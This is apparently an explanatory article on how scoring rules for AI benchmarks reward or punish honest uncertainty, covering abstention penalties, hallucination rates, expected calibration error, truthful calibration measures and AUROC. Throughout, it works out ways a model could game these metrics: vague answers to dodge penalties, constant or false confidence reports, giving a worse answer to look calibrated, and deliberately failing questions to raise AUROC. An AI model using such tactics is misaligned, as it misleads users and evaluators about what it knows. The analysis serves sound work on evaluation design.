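Kalai and colleagues concede that test questions without a stated confidence threshold have an advantage, because people rarely attach one to what they ask a chatbot. A test with a sensible but unstated penalty could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. Stating the penalty removes that part of the task. If every test that penalizes errors states the penalty, a model could also learn to guess whenever no penalty is stated, as in nearly all real questions.

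They also call the experiment stylized. It used one dataset and one deliberately simple safeguard, and each model ran on its default settings, so the figures are not a ranking of the four companies' models.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, and they count SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, among those that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models independently, agrees that grading without penalties encourages models and their makers to attempt everything, but it treats factual questions as a special case. It holds that a model should never make up a fact, whereas an attempt at new code can be useful even if it might not work. Chow's rule supports this distinction. A programmer who can run a test suite can easily discover a bad patch, so errors do little harm and the model should need less confidence to attempt an answer.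 The argument is weaker where tests are sparse, because a faulty patch can then look like a good one.

Evaluators who only want to measure knowledge can use an open rubric that does not penalize wrong answers. The research group Epoch AI does this in its version of the shortened test, *SimpleQA Verified*. Its prompt describes the task as "a guessing game, not a test" and states that wrong answers carry no penalty. Accuracy then reflects what models know, and cautious models are no longer at a disadvantage. However, the result does not show which models will admit ignorance.

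### Answers that a grader cannot call wrong

All these calculations assume that each response is clearly right, wrong or an abstention, but some responses don't fit neatly into these categories. One example in the instructions that Wei and colleagues wrote for SimpleQA's grading model asks how many citations a famous paper has, with a reference answer of 120k. The grader should mark "113k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted, on the grounds that the second answer neither confirms nor contradicts the reference, even though 100k is further from 120k.

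If a model is 80% sure of the exact figure and the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, stating the figure has an expected score of −1 (0.8 − 9 × 0.2). The model can avoid the loss by saying "I don't know" or "around 100k", which both score zero. Anything else that favours responses that look like answers can then break the tie, such as human raters who prefer a helpful tone or a grader that occasionally accepts a vague answer. If the grader accepts one vague answer in ten and never marks one wrong, vague answers average 0.1 points per question at any penalty, so a model that doesn't know the answer scores better by being vague than by abstaining.

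A person who knows only the rough size of a number should give a rough answer, and most listeners would rather hear that than nothing. A vague answer is a misreport when the model believes something more precise and blurs it to avoid the penalty, but the grade can't be used to tell this from honest vagueness. A test that accepts approximate numbers could ask for an interval and grade it with the interval score, which penalizes wide intervals as well as those that miss the true value.

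The grading instructions don't allow a response to list several candidate answers, so "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie" counts as incorrect when the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. But a correct answer gets full marks with or without "I'm not sure", and a wrong answer counts as wrong even when the model flags it as a guess. The scoring therefore gives a model no incentive to indicate which of its answers are uncertain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three-way split into correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves out phrases such as "I would guess", and they would like evaluations to account for this kind of hedging.

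Graders also make mistakes that a model could learn to exploit. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with only two of the grades, which suggests that grading is reliable for short factual answers. It is less reliable for longer work. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language-model judges sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, which rewards bluffing even in a subject with objectively right answers.

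### How newer indices count abstentions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. In the prompt, the company tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The test's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The prompt doesn't state the 50% confidence threshold that this penalty implies, so it falls short of an open rubric.

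Of the first 36 models tested, only three scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but they gave wrong answers to 64% and 81%, respectively, of the questions they didn't get right. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. No model came close to always abstaining, since the lowest attempt rate was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody had yet had a chance to train a model on the index.

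The grading has a fourth category, for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. When the reference answer is 24.8, a model that answers "25" gets zero instead of −1. As in SimpleQA, a model that is unsure of the decimal can round it off and score no worse than if it had abstained.

By late 2026, a model that abstained on every question could no longer rank near the top. On the current 3,000-question version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy. Developers also report net scores themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that describes the model's test results and risks, reports that it abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more correct answers, which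 would count as an improvement by accuracy alone, but it also gave more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

The same leaderboard also publishes a hallucination rate, which is much easier to exploit. It is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions, so a model that never answers gets a perfect 0%. On the current list, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. In an earlier list from Artificial Analysis, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B came first with 1%. Small models may be good at recognizing how little they know, but a general reluctance to answer would also produce a low rate.

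The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. For example, a model that gets 20 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 70 has a rate of 10/80, or 12.5%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had skipped, it still makes 10 errors, but its rate rises to 10/60, or 16.7%, because the denominator excludes correct answers.

This quirk matters because the hallucination rate feeds into a ranking that many people consult, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to its published methodology, version 5.0.1 of the index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%. The index does not include the net score, which has a clear threshold.

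The threshold under this combination can be worked out as before. Let A be a model's accuracy, H its hallucination rate and N the number of questions. Replacing an abstention with an answer that has probability p of being right adds about 10p/N points through accuracy. Through the hallucination rate it costs about 5(1 − p + pH)/((1 − A)N), since a wrong answer adds an error and a right one shrinks the denominator. Answering therefore pays only when

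p > 1/(3 − 2A − H).

For a model with the rates that GPT-5-thinking-mini had on SimpleQA, the threshold is 45%, which is reasonable. For a much stronger model, it can exceed 100%. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and that another 9% were partly correct or unanswered. On 100 questions, it would get 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for the hallucination rate, a total of 10.04. If it also correctly answered one of the questions it had skipped, it would get 8.00 and 2.00, and its total would fall to 10.00.

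The loss is only four hundredths of a point, so developers are unlikely to train a model to withhold high-confidence answers to avoid it. But a developer who used this part of the index to choose among versions of a strong model would favour versions that withheld such answers. Replacing both components with the net score would remove the anomaly and set the threshold at 50% for every model.

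## Expected calibration error as a target

An abstention shows only that a model's confidence was below some threshold. If the model states its confidence as a number, such as "90% sure", developers can check whether its 90% answers are right 90% of the time. They usually summarize the result as expected calibration error (ECE). A model can lower its ECE by stating the same confidence for every answer, even when its internal confidence differs greatly between answers.

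### What ECE measures and what it leaves out

To calculate ECE, an evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin, the evaluator finds the gap between the average stated confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring its sign. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the N answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

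Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 48 of them right (80%). It gives another 40 answers with a confidence of 0.65 and gets 26 right (65%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The Brier score contains a similar quantity. Suppose a forecaster uses only a few distinct values. The value q_k appears n_k times, the event happens in a share o_k of those cases, and its overall frequency is o. The average Brier loss then splits into three parts:

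sum of (n_k/N)(q_k − o_k)² − sum of (n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first part is the squared calibration error. The part with the minus sign, called resolution, is large when the forecaster has separated likely cases from unlikely ones. The last part is the uncertainty in the base rate, which the forecaster can't change by reporting differently.

ECE is the calibration term of the Brier score with absolute gaps instead of squared ones. It has no resolution term, so a forecaster gets no credit for separating easy cases from hard ones. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives an example in which constant forecasts of one half are "well calibrated but rather poor".

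### The same confidence for every answer

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 50 of them and a 50% chance on the other 50, and it can distinguish the two groups. If it reports 70% confidence in every answer, it is calibrated, because an average of 70 answers will be right. But a user can't tell which answers have the 90% chance.

| Report on the surer 50 | Report on the other 50 | Expected Brier score | Expected ECE |
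|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (honest) | 0.50 (honest) | 0.170 | 0.045 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.033 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.211 | 0.041 |
| 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.212 | 0.035 |

Lower is better in both columns. The honest reports have the best Brier score but the worst ECE, so ECE is improper on a finite set of questions.

The honest reports score worse because of sampling noise. Even a perfectly calibrated model rarely gets exactly 45 right among the 50 answers it is surer of and exactly 25 right among the other 50. If it gets two too many right in one group and two too few in the other, the errors cancel when all 100 answers share a bin, but both count when each group has its own bin, because ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error.

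The table also shows that an uncalibrated report can beat an honest one. A model that always states 0.73 is overconfident by three points, yet its expected ECE is lower than the honest model's. In the last row, the model is slightly less confident in the answers that are more likely to be correct. With ten bins, both reports fall into the same bin, so ECE doesn't detect that their order is reversed.

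Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove a stronger result. Replacing every report in a list with the list's average never raises ECE, no matter what the outcomes are. This is because the absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values. In the example, reporting 0.7 throughout therefore never scores worse than honest reporting. It scores better on about 36% of test sets and the same on the rest. Hartline and colleagues show that averaging also never worsens the score under any calibration measure known before theirs.

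A developer who compares two saved versions of a model by ECE will thus tend to keep the one that gives less information. Adding more questions shrinks both errors without changing which is smaller. With 10,000 questions in the same proportions, the expected ECE is about 0.0045 for honest reporting and 0.0033 for the constant report. Both reach zero only with unlimited data.

ECE penalizes an honest model more when it distinguishes its answers more finely. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, consider n cases whose true probabilities are evenly spaced from 1/n to 1. If the evaluator gives every distinct report its own bin, each bin holds one case, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. A forecaster who honestly reports the true probabilities then has an expected ECE of about 0.33, however large n is. With ten bins and 1,000 cases,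 that falls to about 0.031, which is still higher than the 0.010 expected for a forecaster who always reports 0.5.

The number of bins can therefore change which model looks better calibrated. Lu and colleagues compared saved versions of a small image classifier that had the same architecture but were trained on different amounts or selections of data. Reducing the number of bins from 2,000 to 5 reversed the relationship between the usual calibration error and prediction quality. The relationship stayed much the same with measures that do not reward misreporting, which are described below.

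An overconfident model's ECE can fall just because the model gets more answers right. For instance, a model that always claims certainty has an ECE equal to its error rate. Some variants of ECE are even easier to exploit. To isolate overconfidence, Ma and colleagues also report "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. A model that stated zero confidence in every answer would get a perfect score on this metric.

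### Correcting past errors with false reports

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can do better than by reporting the same probability every time. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence in which such a forecaster always gets a perfect ECE by lying.

In a simple version, the forecaster predicts 100 fair coin flips, then 100 events that certainly won't happen, then 100 that certainly will. Honest reports are 0.5 for each flip, 0 for each impossible event and 1 for each certain one. If 56 of the flips come up heads, the 0.5 reports are off by 6 percentage points. They make up a third of all reports, so the ECE is 0.02.

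But the forecaster still has 200 easy cases. If they report 0.5 for 12 of the impossible events, there are 112 reports of 0.5, and exactly half of those events, 56, happened. The remaining reports of 0 and 1 are all correct, so the ECE is zero. If there had been only 44 heads, the forecaster could have reported 0.5 for 12 of the certain events instead, and there are enough easy cases to correct any imbalance.

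Honest reporting has an expected ECE of about 0.013 in this example. In general, its expected ECE shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, while the ECE of dishonest reporting is always zero. But dishonest reporting worsens the Brier score, which rises from 0.083 to 0.093 with 56 heads because each false forecast of 0.5 adds a squared error of 0.25.

In the version Haghtalab and colleagues use, an impossible event and then a certain one follow each coin flip. The forecaster offsets the calibration error from each flip within two steps by saying 0.5 for the impossible event after heads, or for the certain event after tails.

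The strategy also works when no event is certain. Haghtalab and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth calibration error, which doesn't use bins, on any series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Over T events, an honest forecaster's total error grows at least as fast as √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep the total to a power of log T.

This exploit requires knowing whether earlier answers were right, which a language model does not learn when taking an ordinary benchmark. It could matter for a system that makes daily forecasts and sees the results, or for a developer who adjusts such a system as its record accumulates.

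### Calibration without knowledge

Hartline and colleagues credit ECE to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who also proved a theorem in 1998 that limits what we can infer from a low ECE. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) summarizes the theorem as showing that even an uninformed forecaster can be calibrated, whatever process generates the events. The standard definition of calibration, given in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023), requires the calibration error to go to zero even if an adversary chooses the events and adapts to the forecaster.

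The forecaster has to choose some reports at random, because an adversary who could predict each report could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would be off by at least 50 points, so the ECE would be at least 50 points. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits Oakes with proving that no deterministic method is calibrated on every sequence, and Foster and Vohra with showing that random choices solve the problem.

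A simple version of the method uses ten possible forecasts, 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, each standing for a band ten points wide. Before each day, the forecaster checks how often it has rained after each forecast. If they have never used one of the values, or if the frequency after it lies within its band, they state that value. Otherwise, every frequency lies outside its band. It must have rained too often after forecasts of 5%, because the frequency can't be below zero, and too rarely after forecasts of 95%. So there must be two neighbouring values where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one.

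The forecaster picks one of these two at random. Rain would improve the record of the higher value and worsen that of the lower one, and a dry day would do the opposite. The forecaster can choose the value with the larger accumulated error less often, so that the expected improvement and damage balance whatever the weather does. An adversary who cannot see the random choice in advance then cannot keep pushing the errors up. Over time, the forecasts come within about five percentage points of the observed frequencies, and narrower bands bring them closer.

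This forecaster never looks at the sky and, like the forecaster with the coin flips, chooses reports to correct their past record. A low ECE over a long record therefore doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about individual events.

However, an uninformed forecaster becomes calibrated slowly. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, report that the average error under Foster and Vohra's method shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3). Later researchers improved this rate slightly, but also proved that no method can guarantee a rate of 1/√T against an adversary.

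### Making dishonesty less profitable

Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, at least approximately. Exact truthfulness is the counterpart of propriety for scoring a whole series of forecasts. They also require completeness and soundness, because a measure that always equals zero would be truthful but useless. A measure is complete if a calibrated forecaster's average error approaches zero as forecasts accumulate, and sound if a miscalibrated forecaster's average error stays above zero. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because an honest forecaster of fair coin flips has an average loss of 0.25 no matter how many flips there are.

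Their own measure starts from smooth calibration error, which weights reports instead of sorting them into bins. Each weight is between −1 and 1, and similar reports must get similar weights. The error is the largest weighted sum of the differences between outcomes and reports that any such weights can produce. A tiny change in a report therefore changes the score only slightly, whereas under ECE it can move the report into another bin.

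Haghtalab and colleagues add random subsampling to the smooth calibration error. They keep or drop each forecast with equal probability, calculate this measure on those that remain, and average over all possible selections. A forecaster can no longer reliably cancel an earlier error, because a selection may include the error and leave out the false report meant to offset it.

In the example with 100 coin flips, the expected total error without subsampling is 4.0 for the honest forecaster and 0 for the dishonest one. With subsampling, the figures are about 2.8 and 2.1, so the dishonest forecaster's error is still lower, but only by about a quarter. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, with subsampling, an honest forecaster's expected error is never more than a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable. Subsampling adds noise that no strategy can avoid, and this noise is of the same order as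 the honest forecaster's sampling error.

A fixed multiple is a weak guarantee for a metric that developers optimize, because training can still exploit an advantage of a quarter. But the result showed that calibration measures can limit how much they reward dishonesty.

### Measures based on decisions

People often want calibrated forecasts so that they can act on them. U-Calibration, a measure that Qiao and Zhao examine, scores forecasts by how well they serve this purpose. It is the largest regret of any possible user who trusts the forecasts, where regret is how much better the user would have done by acting on one constant forecast.

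Qiao and Zhao show that U-Calibration is not truthful, even with subsampling. One reason is that it rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. The other is that a tiny change in a forecast can change a decision. For example, someone who carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 50% acts differently at 49.9% and 50.1%.

The second problem affects every measure of this kind. Consider a sequence of nearly fair coins in which the chance of heads rises very slightly after each head and falls by the same small kind of step after each tail. Each change is half the size of the one before, so later changes never fully undo an earlier one. An honest forecaster reports the exact chance each time.

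Suppose a user's threshold happens to equal the final chance, and the user bets on heads when the forecast is above it and on tails when it is below. Every forecast before a tail was above the threshold, because the chance then fell and never fully recovered, and every forecast before a head was below it. The user loses every bet, while someone who always bet on the same side would have won about half. A measure that reflects users' regret must therefore give the honest forecaster a total error proportional to T. But a forecaster who says 0.5 every time is almost exactly right about a series of nearly fair coins. If the measure is complete, that forecaster's total error grows much more slowly, so the slightly dishonest forecaster ends up with a lower error than the honest one.

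The sequence works only if the probabilities line up very precisely, and Qiao and Zhao show that adding a little random noise to them removes most of the problem. For each possible threshold, their own measure, step calibration, adds up the differences between outcome and report over all reports at or below that threshold. It then uses the largest total in absolute value. With subsampling and noise of size c, honest reporting comes within a factor of roughly √log(1/c) of the best possible score, plus a small additional term.

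### Exact truthfulness for a fixed batch

The problem is easier when nobody learns any outcome until all the reports are in, as on a typical language-model benchmark. Hartline and colleagues constructed the first calibration measure for this setting that is complete, sound and exactly truthful.

To compute averaged two-bin calibration error, the evaluator picks a boundary between 0 and 1 and puts reports below it in one bin and the rest in the other. In each bin, the evaluator adds up the differences between reports and outcomes and squares the total. The evaluator then adds the two squares and divides by T², where T is the number of reports. The score is the average of this result over all possible boundaries.

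To see why honesty is optimal, take one bin, and let p_t be the true probability and q_t the report for case t. If the outcomes are independent, the expected square of the bin's total is

(sum of (q_t − p_t))² + sum of p_t(1 − p_t).

Honest reports make the first term zero, and the second term is sampling noise. Each case belongs to exactly one bin, so the noise terms add up to the same amount whichever bins the reports fall into, and a forecaster gains nothing by moving reports between bins.

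The usual squared version of ECE lacks this property because it divides each bin's squared total by the number of cases in the bin, which gives noise more weight in small bins. In the example with 100 questions, the honest model's expected error is 0.0034 under this version, while the model that always says 0.7 has an expected error of 0.0017. The new measure gives both models 0.0017.

The two models tie only because there are exactly 50 questions of each kind. If the evaluator instead draws each question at random from a large pool with equal shares of the two kinds, the honest model's expected score is still 0.0017, but the constant model's is 0.0021. These are their Brier scores divided by 100. Hartline and colleagues prove that honesty is the only optimal strategy under this kind of random sampling. But its advantage shrinks as the test grows, because a complete measure must approach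 zero for every calibrated model, including an uninformative one. A developer who wants the model to distinguish safe answers from doubtful ones still needs a score that rewards resolution, such as the Brier score.

Lu and colleagues extend the construction to questions with several possible answers. They treat the probabilities of all the options as a list, add up the errors for each option within a bin, then square those totals and sum them. The same argument works for any binning rule that doesn't use the outcomes.

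It fails if the evaluator looks only at the model's preferred answer and its confidence in that answer, because the model also chooses which answer to give. Most language-model evaluations work this way. Suppose a question has 20 options, and the model believes that A has a 50% chance of being right and B has a 10% chance. Choosing A and reporting 0.5 adds noise of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Choosing B and reporting 0.1 adds only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the model looks better calibrated if it gives the worse answer. Tan and colleagues call a similar incentive in training "confidence reward hacking".

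Lu and colleagues correct this by adding the model's error rate, divided by the number of questions, to the score. The penalty for an honest report on an answer with probability p changes from p(1 − p) to 1 − p², before dividing by the square of the number of questions. The penalty is now 0.75 for choosing A and 0.99 for choosing B. Since 1 − p² falls as p rises, the model does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its confidence honestly. The correction is at most one divided by the number of questions, so it hardly affects the score on a large test.

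### Why exact truthfulness fails in sequence

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful for forecasters who see outcomes as they go. Whether such a measure existed had previously been unclear.

Their argument is simplest for measures that ignore the order of the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster faces n fair coin flips followed by n events that are certain to happen. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 for each flip and 1 for each certain event.

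Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of heads for each of n fair coin flips, then the probability of each of n events that are certain to happen. One forecaster reports honestly unless every flip comes up tails, in which case they keep reporting 0.5 for the certain events. Their record then contains 2n reports of 0.5, and the event happened in exactly half of those cases, so they look perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. After the same flips, an honest forecaster's record contains n reports of 0.5 for events that never happened and n correct reports of 1, so they look badly miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.25.

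For a large enough n, a complete and sound measure that ignores order must give the first record a lower error than the second. The dishonest forecaster therefore scores better when every flip is tails and the same otherwise. All tails has only a 1 in 2ⁿ chance, but that is enough to give the dishonest forecaster a better expected score. A truthful measure would have to give the better score to the record that looks miscalibrated, so it would fail to detect miscalibration.

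Some measures depend on order, so Gokul and colleagues also prove the result without assuming that order is irrelevant. They compare two ways of generating a record at random. In the calibrated version, every report is 0.5, and each event happens half the time. In the miscalibrated version, the report is 0.5 when the event doesn't happen and 1 when it does. A complete and sound measure must eventually give the miscalibrated version a higher expected error.

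They then turn the calibrated version into the miscalibrated one, one position at a time. Since the expected error is higher at the end than at the start, it must rise at some step. That step changes only the report made when the event happens, from 0.5 to 1. So after some earlier history, reporting 0.5 for an event that happens gives a lower expected error than reporting 1.

We still need a situation in which this report is a lie. In the one we use, the true probabilities before the chosen position match the reports in that history, the event at the chosen position is certain, and all later events are fair coin flips. The history has a positive chance of occurring, and a forecaster who sees it does better by reporting 0.5 for the certain event and can report honestly on every other event.

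With 100 forecasts, the proof guarantees a gain of only about 3 × 10⁻³² times the difference between the expected errors of the two versions. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect measure but not one that comes extremely close.

Gokul and colleagues construct one by starting with an ordinary calibration measure and changing it in two ways:

score = max(calibration error − τ, 0) + λ × average Brier loss.

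The allowance τ shrinks towards zero as forecasts accumulate, but it stays well above an honest forecaster's normal sampling error. Honest forecasters therefore almost always get zero for the first part, so they have no bad luck to offset by misreporting. The second part is the Brier score multiplied by a small weight λ. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, no strategy gives a lower expected value for this part than honest forecasting.

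Let V be the honest forecaster's expected Brier loss. Honest reporting has an expected score of at most λV + ηV, where η is a very small number that covers the rare cases in which sampling error exceeds the allowance. Every other strategy has an expected score of at least λV. The expected score of honest reporting is therefore at most 1 + η/λ times the best possible.

When smooth calibration error is the starting measure, η shrinks much faster than λ as the number of forecasts, T, grows. With a million forecasts, setting both τ and λ to T to the power −1/4 makes each of them 0.032. If a million forecasts are enough for the bound to apply, dishonesty can improve the score by at most about two parts in ten million, but the first part of the score does not count any calibration error below 0.032.

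### Training a model to close the gap

Ma and colleagues' improper reward, described earlier, also increases as a language model closes the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The target for confidence combines the correctness of the answer with the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the same question. The confidence reward affects only the words that express confidence, and a separate correctness reward affects the reasoning.

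The confidence reward compares confidence with accuracy on each question instead of over a whole bin, so it doesn't favour the constant report that ECE favours. On the 100 questions in the example, with equal weights and a large group, honest reports get an average penalty of 0.17, while a constant report of 0.7 gets 0.25. The best strategy is to report 0.95 on the questions the model is surer of and anything from 0.25 to 0.75 on the others.

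The best report depends on how the target blends the answer's correctness with the group's share of correct answers. If the target is only the answer's correctness, the penalty is the absolute error, and the best report is always 0 or 1. If the target is only the group's share, the best report is close to the model's true success rate on that question, though not always equal to it. With groups of eight, a model that solves a question more than about 92% of the time does best by claiming certainty, because all eight attempts will be correct more often than not. Using only the group's share also gives the model no reason to be less confident in its wrong answers to a question than in its right ones.

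| Weight on the group's share | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 | 60.5% | 0.209 |

In these results, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, using only the group's share produced the highest ECE, even though it should come closest to rewarding honesty. It did best on the easiest set, with an ECE of 0.038, but reached 0.433 on problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Ma and colleagues argue that feedback on individual answers helps the model make finer distinctions. Another likely reason is that the model was heavily overconfident when training began, so on problems it usually gets wrong, a reward that pushes confidence towards zero initially moves it in the right direction.

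In these experiments, the model reported different levels of confidence for different answers. Ma and colleagues describe its confidence reports as balanced and continuous, and the model became much better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

Later work found less variety. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that trained confidence collapses to a handful of values in practice. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* retested the reward of Ma and colleagues alongside others. On benchmarks, the trained model had a lower ECE than the original and was somewhat better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. During training, however, this ranking got worse as ECE fell, and eight attempts at a question produced fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values on average.

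This resembles the constant-report exploit, but ECE's incentives probably did not cause it, because the same thing happened with a reward based on the strictly proper Brier score. According to the retest, it happened because the starting model stated only a few high values, which left training little else to reinforce.

The clearest case of ECE improving while confidence became less informative comes from another method in the same paper, fine-tuning a model on examples with calibrated confidence values, without reinforcement learning. On general reasoning questions unlike those in training, ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255. But the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, fell from 65.7% to 61.2%. The Brier score still improved, from 0.45 to 0.29, because the original model was so overconfident that better calibration outweighed the loss of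 ranking ability.

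## Ranking metrics for selective answering

Developers often want a system to act only on the answers it is most confident in and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model, which researchers call selective prediction. A clinic that lets a model handle only the tenth of questions it is most confident about needs those to be the questions the model is most likely to get right, but it can tolerate a stated confidence of 0.6 that should have been 0.9. Several popular metrics therefore depend only on the order of a model's confidence reports, not on their values.

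AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every confidence cut-off, using the same two rates as Peirce's tornado score.

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as a system drops its least confident answers one by one. Coverage is the share of answers it keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

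Two rankings of the same answers can have the same AUROC but different AURCs. For example, two right and two wrong answers can be ranked from most to least confident as right, wrong, wrong, right or as wrong, right, right, wrong. Both orders have an AUROC of 0.5. In the first, the error rates among the top one, two, three and four answers are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, which averages to an AURC of 0.417. The second has an AURC of 0.583.

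### Distortions that keep the order

In the ECE example, a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 50% chance on each of another 50. If the results match those chances, honest reports of 0.9 and 0.5 give an AUROC of 0.74. Reports of 0.99 and 0.98 give the same AUROC and AURC because they keep the questions in the same order. But the expected Brier score worsens from 0.17 to 0.29, and half the answers reported at 0.98 are wrong. So neither AUROC nor AURC can be strictly proper for stated probabilities.

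The distortion does harm when a user reads the number as a probability, but little if someone chooses the cut-off from data. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aimed for 75% accuracy on medical exam questions, choosing a cut-off on 1,272 questions and applying it to 1,273 others. This procedure works equally well on any scale that keeps the answers in the same order.

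Conversely, rescaling confidence values can't fix a bad ranking. Luo and colleagues took a severely overconfident model trained only for correctness and applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that pulls all confidence values towards the middle. The model's values had ranged from 0.5 to 1, and scaling compressed them to between about 0.50 and 0.62. The risk-coverage curve did not change, and no cut-off reached 75% accuracy.

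### When AUROC favours a false order

A ranking metric should at least reward a model for ranking its answers by its actual confidence, but *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (Byrne, 2015) shows that AUROC on a finite set of cases doesn't always do so. In Byrne's example, with its four events treated here as four answers, the model believes that exactly one of three outcomes will occur.

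| Outcome | Probability | AUROC, honest order | AUROC, answer 3 moved to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only answers 1 and 2 are right | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only answer 3 is right | 7/16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only answer 4 is right | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected AUROC | | 0.646 | 0.688 |

In an example with four answers, answers 1 and 2 each have a 50% chance of being right and answer 3 has a 44% chance, but the model gets a higher expected AUROC by ranking answer 3 first. AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer is ranked higher. There are four such pairs if two answers are right but only three if one is, so each pair counts for more when only one answer is right, which is when answer 3 can be right.

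Byrne proves that the honest order gives the highest expected AUROC if the forecaster knows in advance how many events will happen, or if the events are independent. The same is true if the events are independent given some unknown factor and the order is the same whatever that factor turns out to be. If the factor changes the order, a dishonest order can score higher. In another of Byrne's examples, a forecaster ranks 100 events and is unsure which of two models of the world is correct. Averaged over the two models, ten of the events have a probability of 0.675 and the other ninety 0.70. The honest order therefore puts the ninety first, but putting the ten first raises the expected AUROC from 0.496 to 0.504.

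Byrne calls the four-event example "rather contrived" and notes that both examples involve extreme dependence between events. Something similar could happen on a language-model test if one misunderstanding affected many answers, but a model that answers each question separately could hardly exploit it. Removing the division is a simple fix, as Byrne shows that the count of correctly ordered pairs always rewards the honest order. AURC also rewards the honest order if the answers are fixed, because an error's weight depends only on its rank. Expected AURC is therefore lowest when the answers most likely to be right are ranked highest.

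### Raising AUROC by failing on purpose

Byrne's theorems take the events as given, but a language model also produces the answers that the evaluator grades. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has an AUROC of 0.70. It then deliberately gives wrong answers to 20 randomly chosen questions that it would have got right, and states zero confidence in each of those answers.

The model now has 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones. A right answer still outranks one of the 40 original errors 70% of the time, and it outranks the 20 deliberate errors every time. The new AUROC is

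(40 × 0.70 + 20 × 1)/60 = 0.80,

while accuracy has fallen from 60% to 40%. The model doesn't even need to know which answers are right. If it spoils a random third of all its answers, accuracy again falls to 40%, and AUROC rises to 0.87.

Tan and colleagues found that some rewards based on stated probabilities can teach a model to fail on purpose, by answering selected questions wrongly or abstaining, with low confidence in either case. Other rewards of this type resist the exploit. These findings are not direct evidence about AUROC.

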